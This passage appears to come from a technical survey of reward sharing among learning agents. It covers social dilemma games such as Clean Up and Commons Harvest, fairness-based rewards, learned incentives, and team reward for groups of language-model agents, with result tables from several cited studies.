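Willis and colleagues checked the two levels by training new groups, with each agent starting from a policy that had learned the game alone. These groups learned to cooperate at s* and under full sharing, but not without sharing. In both games, the groups trained at s* earned the most. Groups trained slightly above s* also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. Willis and colleagues still recommend s*, because a group that has already become selfish might not learn to cooperate at a higher value.

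They suggest that training at s* did best because it leaves each agent a larger individual incentive, which may make credit assignment easier and prevent lazy agents. The earlier noise formula is consistent with this explanation, since it implies that seven agents at these levels need about 2 to 2.5 times as much experience as selfish agents, compared with 7 times under full sharing.

The explanation is still a conjecture, because Willis and colleagues didn't measure how noisy the learning signal was or count idle agents. In the stepwise runs, the totals just below s* were also not significantly worse than the best. A direct test would be to train the fully shared group on much larger batches, which would reduce the noise without changing the incentives and should shrink the gap if noise is the cause.

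Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, found a much larger gap in their own version of Clean Up. Willis and two of his co-authors also worked on this study, so it is not an independent replication. The table shows the group's total reward as the weight on another agent's reward rises from 0 to 1, relative to a weight of 1 on the agent's own reward.

| Game | 0 (selfish) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (full sharing) |
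|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Willis and colleagues' agents did best in Clean Up at s = 0.25, which corresponds to a weight of 0.5 with seven agents. With full sharing, they earned 54% as much. This makes it more plausible that some individual reward helps agents learn, although the totals at 0.5 and 0.75 varied widely between runs.

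Commons Harvest fits less well. Guo and colleagues looked for the smallest weight that brought the total within 5% of the best, and only full sharing qualified, whereas Willis and colleagues' agents had recovered at a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0.75 narrowly missed the 5% cutoff, but at 0.5 the total was a third below the best. A measured threshold therefore depends on the learning method and the definition of success as well as the game.

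In Gift Refinement, agents gain by giving tokens to one another. Basing any part of an agent's reward on its own results lowered the group's total considerably, so partial sharing is not always better than full sharing.

### A full-time cleaner

Willis and colleagues recorded one of their Clean Up groups before and after training with sharing. Before, three agents cleaned the river at the start, left for the orchard when apples appeared, and came back only when apples had stopped growing. Afterward, one of the three cleaned full time. It picked no apples, and its only reward came from the apples its teammates picked.

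Under this formula with s = 0.25, an agent keeps a quarter of each apple it picks and receives an eighth of each apple a teammate picks. Cleaning gives it more reward than picking if the cleaning adds more than two apples to the others' harvest for each apple the cleaner gives up. If the cleaner picks nothing and the other six pick equal amounts, its reward after sharing is 86% of what each of them receives.

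The recording shows a single group, so we can't tell how often a full-time cleaner emerges.

### A game that only looks like a dilemma

Sharing did not help in the third game Willis and colleagues tested, Externality Mushrooms. Five agents eat mushrooms of four colors. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split equally among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3, split among the other four. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones, so agents can use them as a punishment. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same color grow.

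In the mushroom game, the group's total fell slightly with sharing. Willis and colleagues found that eating green mushrooms is the better choice even for a selfish agent, so the game is not the dilemma it appears to be. A red mushroom gives the agent 1 and a green one only 0.4, but eating green ones makes more of them grow, and the agent gets another 0.4 for each one its teammates eat.

The agents had already learned the behavior that was good for the group before reward sharing began, because they started in small groups. An agent playing alone gets 2 from a green mushroom, and an agent in a pair gets 1, the same as from a red one. When five of these agents played together, selfish reward already favored this behavior, so sharing had no conflict to correct and probably just made learning harder.

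Selfish agents that learned directly in the five-agent game ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little, although each would have gained by switching to green. They failed to learn about a delayed benefit, so a poor result for the group does not prove that its members' interests conflict.

In Guo and colleagues' Mushrooms game, by contrast, sharing raised the total from 232 to 415. A likely reason is that their agents had not first learned the value of green mushrooms in small groups. Under full sharing, green is better from the start because it immediately adds 2 to the group's total, while red adds only 1. Sharing could help even without a dilemma, by bringing forward a benefit that selfish agents learn about too late. But the two games differ in other ways, and Guo and colleagues classify theirs as a social dilemma.

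### Rewards that compare agents

Several methods make an agent's reward depend on how its earnings compare with everyone else's, and they can favor quite different behavior from averaging.

Guo and colleagues tested McKee and colleagues' target angle in Clean Up. Groups with a target of 45°, which means equal rewards, earned a total of 51, while groups with a target of 90° earned 1,410. If nobody cleans, rewards are equal because everyone earns nothing. In Coins, a two-agent game, the 45° target did nearly as well as 90°. Guo and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the 90° target, so 45° might do better in Clean Up with a different strength.

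Hughes and colleagues used a formula that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed to explain human behavior:

u_i = ρ_i − [α/(n − 1)]·Σ max(ρ_j − ρ_i, 0) − [β/(n − 1)]·Σ max(ρ_i − ρ_j, 0)

Both sums run over the other agents. The α term penalizes an agent for earning less than others, and the β term penalizes it for earning more. Hughes and colleagues describe them as simple models of envy and guilt. Because agents eat at different times, each agent compares running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

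For an agent ahead of everyone else, the formula reduces to (1 − β)ρ_i plus β times the others' average, which is ordinary reward sharing with s = 1 − β. For an agent behind everyone else, it becomes (1 + α)ρ_i minus α times the others' average. That agent gains when the others lose, and no team weight between 0 and 1 creates this incentive.

Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If one of five agents earns 10 and the rest earn nothing, α = 5 gives each of the other four a reward of −12.5, so they would do better if nobody earned anything. Averaging the five rewards would give each agent 2.

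### The role of punishment

In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, groups of five agents played versions of both apple games in which any agent could fine another. Each fine reduced the target's reward by 50 and the imposing agent's reward by 1.

In Clean Up, when all five agents had the guilt term, two of them cleaned consistently and the group's total reward was high. Cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce the guilt penalty, because it lets the others catch up. Most of the group needed to have the term, since agents without it could exploit those that had it.

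In Commons Harvest, the guilt term helped only slightly and the envy term helped much more, even when only one agent had it. That agent fined others that were ahead of it, and they learned to eat less. The method thus depends on the agents having a way to punish. The group also lost a large part of its total reward to fines. In Clean Up, the envy term did not help, because fines can make picking apples less attractive but do not reward cleaning.

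When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra penalties, the benefit disappeared, so the penalties seem to work partly by giving agents an immediate signal about damage that would otherwise show up much later.

A more recent experiment, in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), had a much worse result. It trained seven inequity-averse agents in Commons Harvest with the same fines, and their total reward averaged −1,935 over eight runs. Apples only add reward, so the agents must have been fining one another heavily. The results varied enormously between runs, so a few very bad ones may account for most of the loss.

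### Agents with unequal opportunities

An agent can receive less reward than another without having been treated worse, so comparing raw rewards can mislead. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and always serves five extra years. If that prisoner defects while the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the cooperator three, which makes the defector look like the victim if only raw rewards are compared.

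The test used Commons Harvest with ten agents, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. An agent could hit another with a beam that removed the agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. With the inequity-aversion formula, the low-reward agents incurred such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. With a 45° target angle, the low-reward agents aimed their beams at the high-reward ones, which reduced the difference in rewards.

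Demir and colleagues made three changes. They scaled each agent's running total between the lowest and highest values it had reached so far, so that a low-reward agent doing as well as it could no longer appeared to be behind. They weighted the fairness term more heavily for agents with more influence. They also limited each agent's comparisons to agents it could see and agents whose results it had heard about from those in view.

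With these changes, both types of agent harvested more sustainably, and the low-reward agents no longer singled out the others. The same changes helped when agents differed in their abilities, for example when half had a wider beam. Demir and colleagues tested all three changes together, so it is unclear which caused the improvement. A designer also has to choose the weights for each type of agent.

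Averaging rewards would favor high-reward agents, because the group earns most if low-reward agents leave the apples to them. It would not create a reason to attack high-reward agents, since the group loses 1.5 in reward for every apple a removed one would have eaten.

### Combining altruism with fairness

An average can also be adjusted so that equal outcomes count for more. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper released in 2026, use a formula that for two agents is

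u = [s·R_self^p + (1 − s)·R_other^p]^(1/p)

R is the reward an agent collects from now on, with later rewards counting for less. At p = 1 this is ordinary reward sharing, and lowering p penalizes inequality more. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.5, two rewards of 5 combine to 5, but rewards of 9 and 1 combine to only 4, while a plain average gives 5 in both cases.

Wei and colleagues tested the formula on pairs of agents in a harder version of Clean Up, where each attempt to clean had a 50% chance of failing. They used s = 0.3 and p = 0.2 and ran ten trials of each method.

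| Reward | Trials in which both agents cleaned | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Altruism with fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |

With averaged reward, one agent always cleaned and its partner always harvested. Together they cleaned almost as much as pairs trained with the new formula, but got far fewer apples. Having one agent clean full-time may work poorly when it can't keep the river clean alone. In the normal version of the game, both agents cleaned in six of ten trials with the new formula and in none with averaged reward.

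The new method also gave the partner's reward more weight than the agent's own, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fairness. In separate tests, putting more weight on the partner's reward increased total cleaning, up to a point. Lowering p left that total about the same but divided the work and the apples more evenly. In Commons Harvest, fairness helped little even in groups of five, because the agents' rewards were already nearly equal.

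### Estimating other agents' rewards

All these methods require agents to know what others earn. Mohamed and colleagues removed that requirement by having each agent learn to predict its own reward, then use the same predictor to estimate another agent's reward from what it sees that agent do. If an agent has earned a reward of 1 for eating an apple, it assumes that any other agent it sees eating an apple also earns 1.

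They fed these estimates into existing formulas, either adding them to the agent's reward or using them only to adjust how strongly training reinforces each action. They then trained agents from scratch with the chosen settings in eight new runs. The table shows results for five agents in Clean Up and seven in Commons Harvest. "Bonus" means an agent gets extra reward when the others do well.

| Training method | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: poorest agent | Commons Harvest: total | Commons Harvest: poorest agent |
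|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Bonus, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Bonus, estimates in the training update | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

The agents therefore learned to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards, although in Commons Harvest the bonus based on true rewards produced a much higher total. Part of the improvement in that game may have nothing to do with other agents, since a control group in which each agent's own reward was only rescaled earned 302.

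The highest totals came with very unequal outcomes. In Clean Up with the true-reward bonus, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. In Commons Harvest, one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples. This resembles the arrangement Willis and colleagues described, in which one agent harvests and the others stay out of the way.

The more even division came from using the estimated rewards in the training update, not from estimation alone. When Mohamed and colleagues instead added the estimated bonus to the reward, as they had done with the true bonus, the total in Clean Up was 1,512 and the poorest agent again got nothing.

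Under inequity aversion, an agent that has been cleaning seems far behind, even though apples are about to grow for it, and a strong penalty for being ahead can make the other agents stop eating. The look-ahead corrects for this by adding the reward each agent can expect soon. It roughly doubled the total reward in Clean Up, and the five agents divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. When agents could see only part of the map, the look-ahead became unreliable and cooperation collapsed, but the estimated bonus in the training update still worked.

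Mohamed and colleagues also tested whether agents would take turns at an unpleasant job. In their Escape Room game, at least three of five agents must pull a lever, at a penalty of 1 each, so that the others can leave and earn 10 each. Several methods reached or nearly reached the best total of 17, but the same three agents always pulled the lever.

The agents shared the job across the group when training tracked past rewards and gave less weight to the gains of agents that had been ahead. This also lowered the total by about a quarter, because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever on the first step about 35% of the time. If they chose independently, exactly three would pull together in 18% of episodes, which matches the rate Mohamed and colleagues observed.

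## Unequal, partial and learned sharing

Most of the experiments so far used one fixed weight for every agent. A designer can also give agents different weights, have them share only within small teams, or let the weights change during training. Some of these arrangements do better than full sharing, but unequal weights can also let one agent rely on another's work for its reward.

### Populations with mixed preferences

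The target angle that McKee and colleagues use comes from social psychology, where "social value orientation" means how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. For agent i, the actual angle and the training reward are

θ_i = arctan(average reward of the others / ρ_i)

u_i = ρ_i − w·|target − θ_i|

An agent that earns 10 while the others average 5.8 has an angle of 30°. If its target is 75°, it can close the gap by helping the others earn more or by taking less for itself. The weight w sets how much the gap matters.

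McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each game. All agents in a uniform population had the same target, while targets in a mixed population varied around an average with a standard deviation of 6° to 11°. The agents played Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a game much like Commons Harvest. In the table, an equality of 1 means that every agent earned the same, and 0 means that one agent earned everything.

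| Targets | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Clean Up: total reward | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists earned a lot in total but divided it very unequally. An agent meets a 90° target only if it earns nothing while the others earn something, so a whole group can't meet the target at once. Most agents therefore settled into supporting the others, while a few specialized in eating the apples.

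These specialists kept their roles whoever they played with, which is risky when partners change. If ten of the 30 agents only ate and the other 20 only supported, a random group of five would contain no eater about 11% of the time, and nobody would collect the reward that the group's work made possible.

Mixed populations had a higher median reward than uniform ones, so the gain wasn't limited to a few highly rewarded agents. The median was about 1.8 times as high in HarvestPatch and 3.4 times as high in Clean Up.

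That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because it pools all the uniform populations, including the selfish ones, and no uniform population had a target of 60° or 75°. At 45°, the only average target that uniform and mixed populations shared, mixing made little difference in either game. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets was associated with a slightly higher median in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but had no clear effect in Clean Up. The good results at 75° may come mostly from a target that is high but still leaves each agent a reason to eat. Testing a uniform population at 75° would settle the question.

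### How a selfish partner exploits a sharing agent

McKee and colleagues also examined one successful mixed population in each game. Agents with higher targets cleaned more, left for the river while apples were still in view, and more often spared the last apple in a patch. They also tended to earn less relative to the rest of their group.

Unequal sharing can leave one agent worse off than if both were selfish. In the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator gives its partner 3 and a defector takes 1 for itself. Suppose agent A trains on the average of both rewards and agent B trains only on its own. Cooperating adds 1.5 to A's training reward and defecting adds 0.5, so A cooperates, while B defects. A earns nothing and B earns 4, whereas two selfish agents would have earned 1 each.

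Training does not correct this, because A's training reward is 2, the average of 0 and 4, while it would get only 1 if both defected.

The result reverses if A instead gives B half of its reward. B gets 1.5 (half of A's 3) by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so B cooperates. A receives no share of B's reward and defects.

| Arrangement | A | B | Earned by A and B | Held after any transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
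| Both selfish | Defects | Defects | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| A trains on the average of both rewards | Cooperates | Defects | 0 and 4 | 0 and 4 |
| A gives B half of what it earns | Defects | Cooperates | 4 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

An agent becomes exploitable when its reward includes a share of its partner's. If the partner instead receives a share of the agent's reward, the partner has an incentive to work for the agent. When all agents share equally, both effects occur at once, which hides the difference between them.

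Sharing agents are safer if they can choose whom to help. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) studies a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player decides separately how much to cooperate with each of the others. The paper proves that agents that learn to share their losses end up better off than selfish ones in the same group. With ten players, five of them selfish, the formulas give a loss of 8.2 for a sharing agent and 9.8 for a selfish one. If all ten are selfish, each loses 9. The sharing agents cooperate only with one another. They couldn't do this in Clean Up, because anyone can eat the apples that a clean river produces.

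### Sharing within teams

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, divide each agent's reward weight among itself, its team and the whole population. They call the division a credo:

r_i = ψρ_i + φ·(team's average) + ω·(population's average), with ψ + φ + ω = 1

They trained six agents in Clean Up, split into three teams of two. They tested 21 credos, with eight runs of each. The table shows four of these credos, and its last column applies the earlier noise formula.

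| Self, team, population | Share of its own reward an agent keeps | Average reward per agent | Experience needed, compared with selfish agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 17% | 230 | 6 times |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 33% | 306 | 1.8 times |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 60% | 299 | 1.4 times |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 70% | 250 | 1.2 times |

Agents with a little self-interest earned 33% more than agents that shared their reward fully, and agents that shared mainly with their teammate earned about 30% more. Entirely selfish agents did worst.

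In typical runs with full sharing, four agents cleaned and the other two picked over 700 apples each. In the two best arrangements, two agents cleaned and the other four picked about 600 each. That would average 400 per agent across all six agents, well above the reported averages, so the runs shown were either unusually good or lost some reward to fines.

When agents were team-focused, the two cleaners came from different teams, and each had a teammate that picked apples. Both members of the third team picked, so that team benefited from the cleaning without doing any. If each picker collects 600 apples and the credo is 0.2, 0.8 and 0, a cleaner receives 240, its teammate 360 and each member of the third team 600.

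Radke and colleagues suggest that under full sharing the cleaners received so much from the two pickers that they never learned to pick. They also hypothesize that credit assignment gets harder as more agents share. The result points to a failure of learning rather than a conflict of interest, because two more pickers would have raised the total from about 1,400 apples to 2,400 and every agent would have received a sixth of the increase. A failure of learning also fits the last column of the table, although nobody measured the noise.

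Team rewards also led agents to cooperate with agents outside their team. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 25 agents were split into five teams, and each could see which team its partner belonged to. Agents rewarded only for their own team's results had nothing to gain by cooperating with outsiders, but almost all of them did when cooperating meant giving up only a little reward. Radke and colleagues think the agents learned to cooperate with everyone because cooperating with teammates was strongly rewarded and rewards varied less.

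### Learning whom to pay

A designer who doesn't know the right weights can let the agents learn them. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called LIO, which gives each agent an ordinary policy and an incentive function. The incentive function is a neural network that takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs how much extra reward to give each of them.

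Paying could simply be one more action, but ordinary reinforcement learning is bad at learning to use it. A payment changes the recipient's behavior only after the recipient has trained on it, usually over several episodes, whereas the payer's training credits actions with rewards from the same episode. LIO gets around this in four steps:

1. All agents play an episode and pay one another according to their incentive functions.
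2. Each agent updates its policy using its own reward plus the payments it received.
3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each payer works out how slightly different payments in step 1 would have changed its own reward in step 3, and adjusts its incentive function accordingly.

The fourth step multiplies two quantities for each recipient and adds up the results:

(effect of the payment on the recipient's new policy) × (effect of that policy on the payer's reward)

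The agent giving the reward can calculate the first quantity because it knows or estimates the recipient's learning rule. It estimates the second from the new episode.

Yang and colleagues work this out exactly for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. If the payer offers p_C for cooperation and p_D for defection, the recipient's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to

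p_C − p_D − 1

Raising p_C pushes the recipient toward cooperation, which is worth 2 to the payer whatever the payer does. So p_C rises and p_D falls until their difference exceeds 1 and the recipient learns to cooperate. When two LIO agents do this to each other, both end up cooperating.

In this proof, giving reward to another agent doesn't count against the giver. If the full amount did count, the giver would still gain by giving any amount between 1 and 2, so the conclusion is plausible for selfish agents, but the experiments barely test it. In Clean Up, giving a reward of 1 counted against the giver as only 0.0001. Nearly all of the recipient's extra reward was therefore newly created rather than transferred, as in the prosocial bonuses that Willis and colleagues object to.

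In a small version of Clean Up with two agents, one learned to clean while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded it for cleaning. For much of training, the harvester gave more reward for successful cleaning than for shots that missed the pollution. Later it rewarded misses too, probably because its partner no longer missed and the distinction no longer mattered. A partner that then began pretending to clean, by firing shots that missed, could still have collected the reward.

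Yang and colleagues found that ordinary learners did much worse than LIO agents in Clean Up, but Gemp and colleagues got close to the best total with ordinary learners on the same small map. Clean Up therefore provides only weak evidence that agents need LIO. Small versions of Escape Room, the lever-pulling game from the previous section, provide stronger evidence. LIO agents came near the best total there, while agents with a simple payment action succeeded only in some runs.

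LIO also produced a one-sided outcome. When paired with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent defected and paid its partner to cooperate. Not counting the payments, the partner was worse off than if both had defected. It would keep cooperating only while the payments made up the difference, so it had more protection than agent A had in the sharing example above.

### Learning how much to share

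Gemp and colleagues let each agent decide how to spread its own losses over the group. The shares add up to 1, so spreading the losses doesn't change their total. An agent starts with 99% of its own loss, tries a small random change to its shares and holds it for a few training steps. If its results get worse, it shifts its shares in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves them alone.

In a simulated road network, four selfish drivers all took a new shortcut, which lengthened their trips from 65 minutes to 80. Drivers using D3C kept their average trip time close to the best possible. In Clean Up with five agents, full sharing always led to two full-time cleaners, while D3C agents took turns and all earned some apples. D3C can also discover teams. In a model election with two candidates from each of two parties, each candidate ended up dividing about 92% of its loss within its own party.

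In *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, Radke and Tilbury (2023) give each agent a second learner that adjusts the agent's credo every 96 episodes. Starting from full sharing, six agents in Clean Up reached an average reward of 320, compared with 264 when the credo stayed fixed. In one run, an agent switched from cleaning to picking halfway through, which produced the better division of two cleaners and four pickers. These are preliminary results from four runs. Full sharing also did better than in the earlier study, with three cleaners instead of four, after a software update and twice as much training, so the disadvantage of full sharing depends partly on the training setup.

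Sharing with neighbors is useful when there are too many agents to share with all of them. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, trained up to 40 simulated vehicles with a method called CoPO. Each vehicle's reward is

cos(φ)·(own reward) + sin(φ)·(average reward of nearby vehicles)

Here the angle φ sets the weights directly, unlike a target angle, so 45° weights both rewards equally. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that reached their destinations.

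| Training reward | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 71 | 60 | 83 | 72 | 61 |
| Neighbors' average | 66 | 67 | 57 | 72 | 6 |
| All vehicles' average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CoPO | 74 | 79 | 86 | 80 | 65 |

Vehicles trained on the average reward of all vehicles learned nothing useful. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of connecting one vehicle's behavior with that average. CoPO still uses the average to tune the angle φ, by calculating how a different φ would have changed the vehicles' next policies and how those policies would have changed the average. The average is too noisy a signal to teach a vehicle to drive, but it is good enough to set the mean and spread of φ, two numbers shared by all the vehicles.

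Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind used a form of evolution to set the rewards for a population of agents playing a Capture the Flag video game. Each agent had its own rewards for events such as capturing a flag or having a teammate capture one. Copies of stronger agents, with slightly altered rewards, replaced weaker agents, so a reward for a teammate's success could spread only if it helped agents win.

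### Who controls the weight

These methods answer to different interests:

| Method | What training adjusts | What guides the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| LIO | Payments to other agents | The payer's own reward |
| D3C | How an agent spreads its losses | The agent's own loss after sharing |
| Self-tuning credo | An agent's weights on itself, its team and everyone | The agent's own reward after sharing |
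| CoPO | One range of angles for all vehicles | The average reward of all vehicles |
| Capture the Flag | Rewards for events in the game | Winning |

In the last two rows, the designer picks the goal, not the agents. That works when one party trains all the agents. If the agents belong to different owners, each owner has to want its agent to take part.

Letting agents tune their own credo gives some of them a reason to stop sharing. Each agent puts a fraction of its reward into a common pool and draws from the pool in proportion to that fraction, not to the amount it put in. A cleaner has no apples to lose, so it does best by sharing everything. A picker does better by keeping its apples, but if every picker did so, the pool would be empty. In one team in the recorded run, the cleaner did put more weight on the population and the picker more on itself.

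Agents may want to refuse what others give them, but in LIO they can't refuse a reward, and in D3C they can't refuse a share of another agent's loss. Gemp and colleagues compare imposing a loss in this way to stealing and say that a real market would need a stage at which agents could opt out. Passing on a share of a reward creates the same incentive to help as passing on a share of a loss, but a selfish agent would accept only the reward.

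A binding contract is one answer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, both agents could agree that a defector transfers 1.1 of reward to its partner. Defecting then brings an agent −0.1 and cooperating brings it 0, so both cooperate and earn 3 each. Both would accept the contract, because without it they earn only 1 each. They transfer no reward as long as they comply, so each agent still learns from its own results. But someone has to detect defection and enforce the transfer, which is much harder in a game like Clean Up, where the contract would have to define how much cleaning is enough.

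In larger groups, a contract must also take effect only if everyone signs. In the public goods game with five agents and a fund that doubles contributions, each agent gets 2 if all five sign a contract to contribute. If one refuses and the other four still contribute, the one that refused gets 2.6 and the others get 1.6, so a selfish agent would rather not sign. If the contract takes effect only when all five sign, refusing leaves everyone with 1, so signing is the better choice.

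## Teams of language models

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. In a team of models, these tokens make up each agent's private reasoning, its messages to teammates and its commands to tools. To train the team on a shared reward, the designer has to decide which tokens to make more likely, usually from a single score given at the end. In 2025 and 2026, some researchers used one score for the whole team, while others added rewards for individual agents or trained only the agent in charge.

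### From a team's result to its tokens

Most of these methods build on the GRPO algorithm, which compares several attempts at the same problem, as in the calculation in the first section. A team's advantage applies to every token its members wrote. The messages an agent receives serve only as context, so it doesn't learn to repeat what its teammates wrote.

The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. At the start of training, Jha and colleagues' teams succeeded on one task about 3% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, 78% of the groups of eight attempts would have contained no success, so the model would have learned nothing from them.

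Their reward, the team's best score minus a penalty for text, is

R = S·[1 − 0.25·min(1, tokens written by the team / (N·L))]

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. N is the number of agents, and L is the number of tokens each agent may use. An extra agent therefore raises the reward only if it helps the team succeed. In a team of four, an agent that uses all L tokens lowers a successful team's reward by about 0.06. A failed team isn't penalized for the text it generates, because otherwise it could increase its reward by giving up early.

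The text penalty is small, but its influence grows as the team improves. Once the team almost always succeeds, training mostly teaches it to write less. For example, if all eight attempts succeed, four with a reward of 0.95 and four with 0.90, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four attempts had succeeded and four had failed.

### How individual reward led to silence

Jha and colleagues tested this reward on two tasks with teams of four small models. In the first, each agent receives a private number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits all four in order. In the second, each agent explores its own copy of a maze with 27 dead ends, one of which is the exit. A complete search takes up to 780 moves, usually more than a single agent can make, but the agents can tell one another which branches they have tried.

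They compared team reward with several alternatives. With individual reward, agents could still send messages, but each earned reward only for its own success. For the solo-trained model, four copies attempted the maze independently, and the attempt counted as a success if any copy found the exit. The table shows success rates before and after reinforcement learning, on 32 new problems with six attempts each.

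| Training | Sorting: before | Sorting: after | Maze: before | Maze: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward, with messages | 1.6% | 93.2% | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward, with messages | 1.6% | 12.5% | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 1.6% | 34.9% | | |
| Team reward, no messages | | | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Solo training, best of four copies | | | 81.8% | 80.2% |

Individual reward failed at sorting because sending a number helps only the sender's teammates. The share of agents that read their messages before sending their number fell from 20% to 0.4% under team reward but rose to 48% under individual reward, where many agents never sent their number. In the last 50 training updates, agents that sent nothing submitted the correct list more often than agents that sent something (5.6% versus 1.8%), but their teams succeeded about six percentage points less often.

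Individual reward also slightly penalized helping, because each agent's advantage was calculated relative to all 32 agents that attempted the problem, including its own teammates. Suppose an agent's message lets one teammate succeed while the other 31 agents, including the helper, fail. Ignoring the text penalty, the teammate's advantage is about 5.6 and the helper's is −0.18. If nobody had succeeded, the helper's advantage would have been zero. Under team reward, the same success gives both agents an advantage of about 2.6. The experiment therefore tested individual reward combined with some competition between teammates.

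The silence doesn't seem to have been a deliberate strategy. Silent agents mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of their turns, and in 47% they planned to send their number. Many received a teammate's message while still reasoning about the task and then turned to reading their inbox. Late in training, 54% of agents interrupted this way never sent anything, compared with 16% of the others. Individual reward created no training pressure to correct this habit.

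Under team reward, most teams settled on a routine in which each agent announces its number once to everyone. Teams that did this early in training had a success rate about 30 points higher than teams that exchanged direct messages. Most remaining failures occurred when an agent received all four numbers but copied one incorrectly. The routine also worked in teams larger than those in training. With eight agents, it led both alternatives by more than 50 points, but it did poorly with 16. If each transfer of a number works 95% of the time, an agent receives every number 86% of the time in a team of four but only 46% of the time in a team of 16.

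In the maze, individual reward did as well as team reward. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can reach the exit alone, so teammates' reports help it earn its own reward. But an agent gains nothing from sending them. Since the attempt ends when the first agent gets out, telling others about a dead end may help a teammate reach the exit first. The agents had already learned to share from scripted demonstrations, and 200 updates of reinforcement learning may have been too few to undo the habit.

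The demonstrations also make the comparison without messages harder to interpret. Even before reinforcement learning, the team-trained agents did 15 points worse without messages because they had learned to search using them. The comparison with solo-trained copies is a fairer measure of what a team adds. The team-trained agents led those copies by 9.4 points with four agents and 7.3 points with six, but only the lead with six was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The lead disappeared with eight or more agents because the independent copies also nearly always found the exit. Each condition had only one training run, so the large gap in sorting is much better established than the small ones in the maze.

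### One advantage for nine agents

Avalon-M1 applies the same idea to a larger model and much longer tasks. Zarov and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model to run organizations of a lead agent and up to eight specialists. The agents share files and a message board, and each can read everything its teammates have written. The shared advantage comes from comparing the organization's total reward across 16 attempts at each task.

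Collective reward alone doesn't favor teamwork if one agent can earn the same total by working longer. Zarov and colleagues therefore stopped each attempt at a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. They chose tasks that reward partial progress, so that agents working in parallel could earn more before the limit. They also penalized organizations for leaving positions unfilled, so the training doesn't show whether agents would have hired as many colleagues without the penalty.

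After 200 updates, an organization with eight hires beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. The table shows some of the largest gains and losses. The fifth column gives results for a single agent that had to keep working until it had written as much as the organization. The last column gives results for eight agents that worked independently, with a ninth run of the model choosing one of their answers.

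| Benchmark | One agent | Two hires | Eight hires | One agent, as much text | Eight independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Research (DRACO-Internal) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Search (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
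| Coding (SWE-Bench Pro V2, Hard) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
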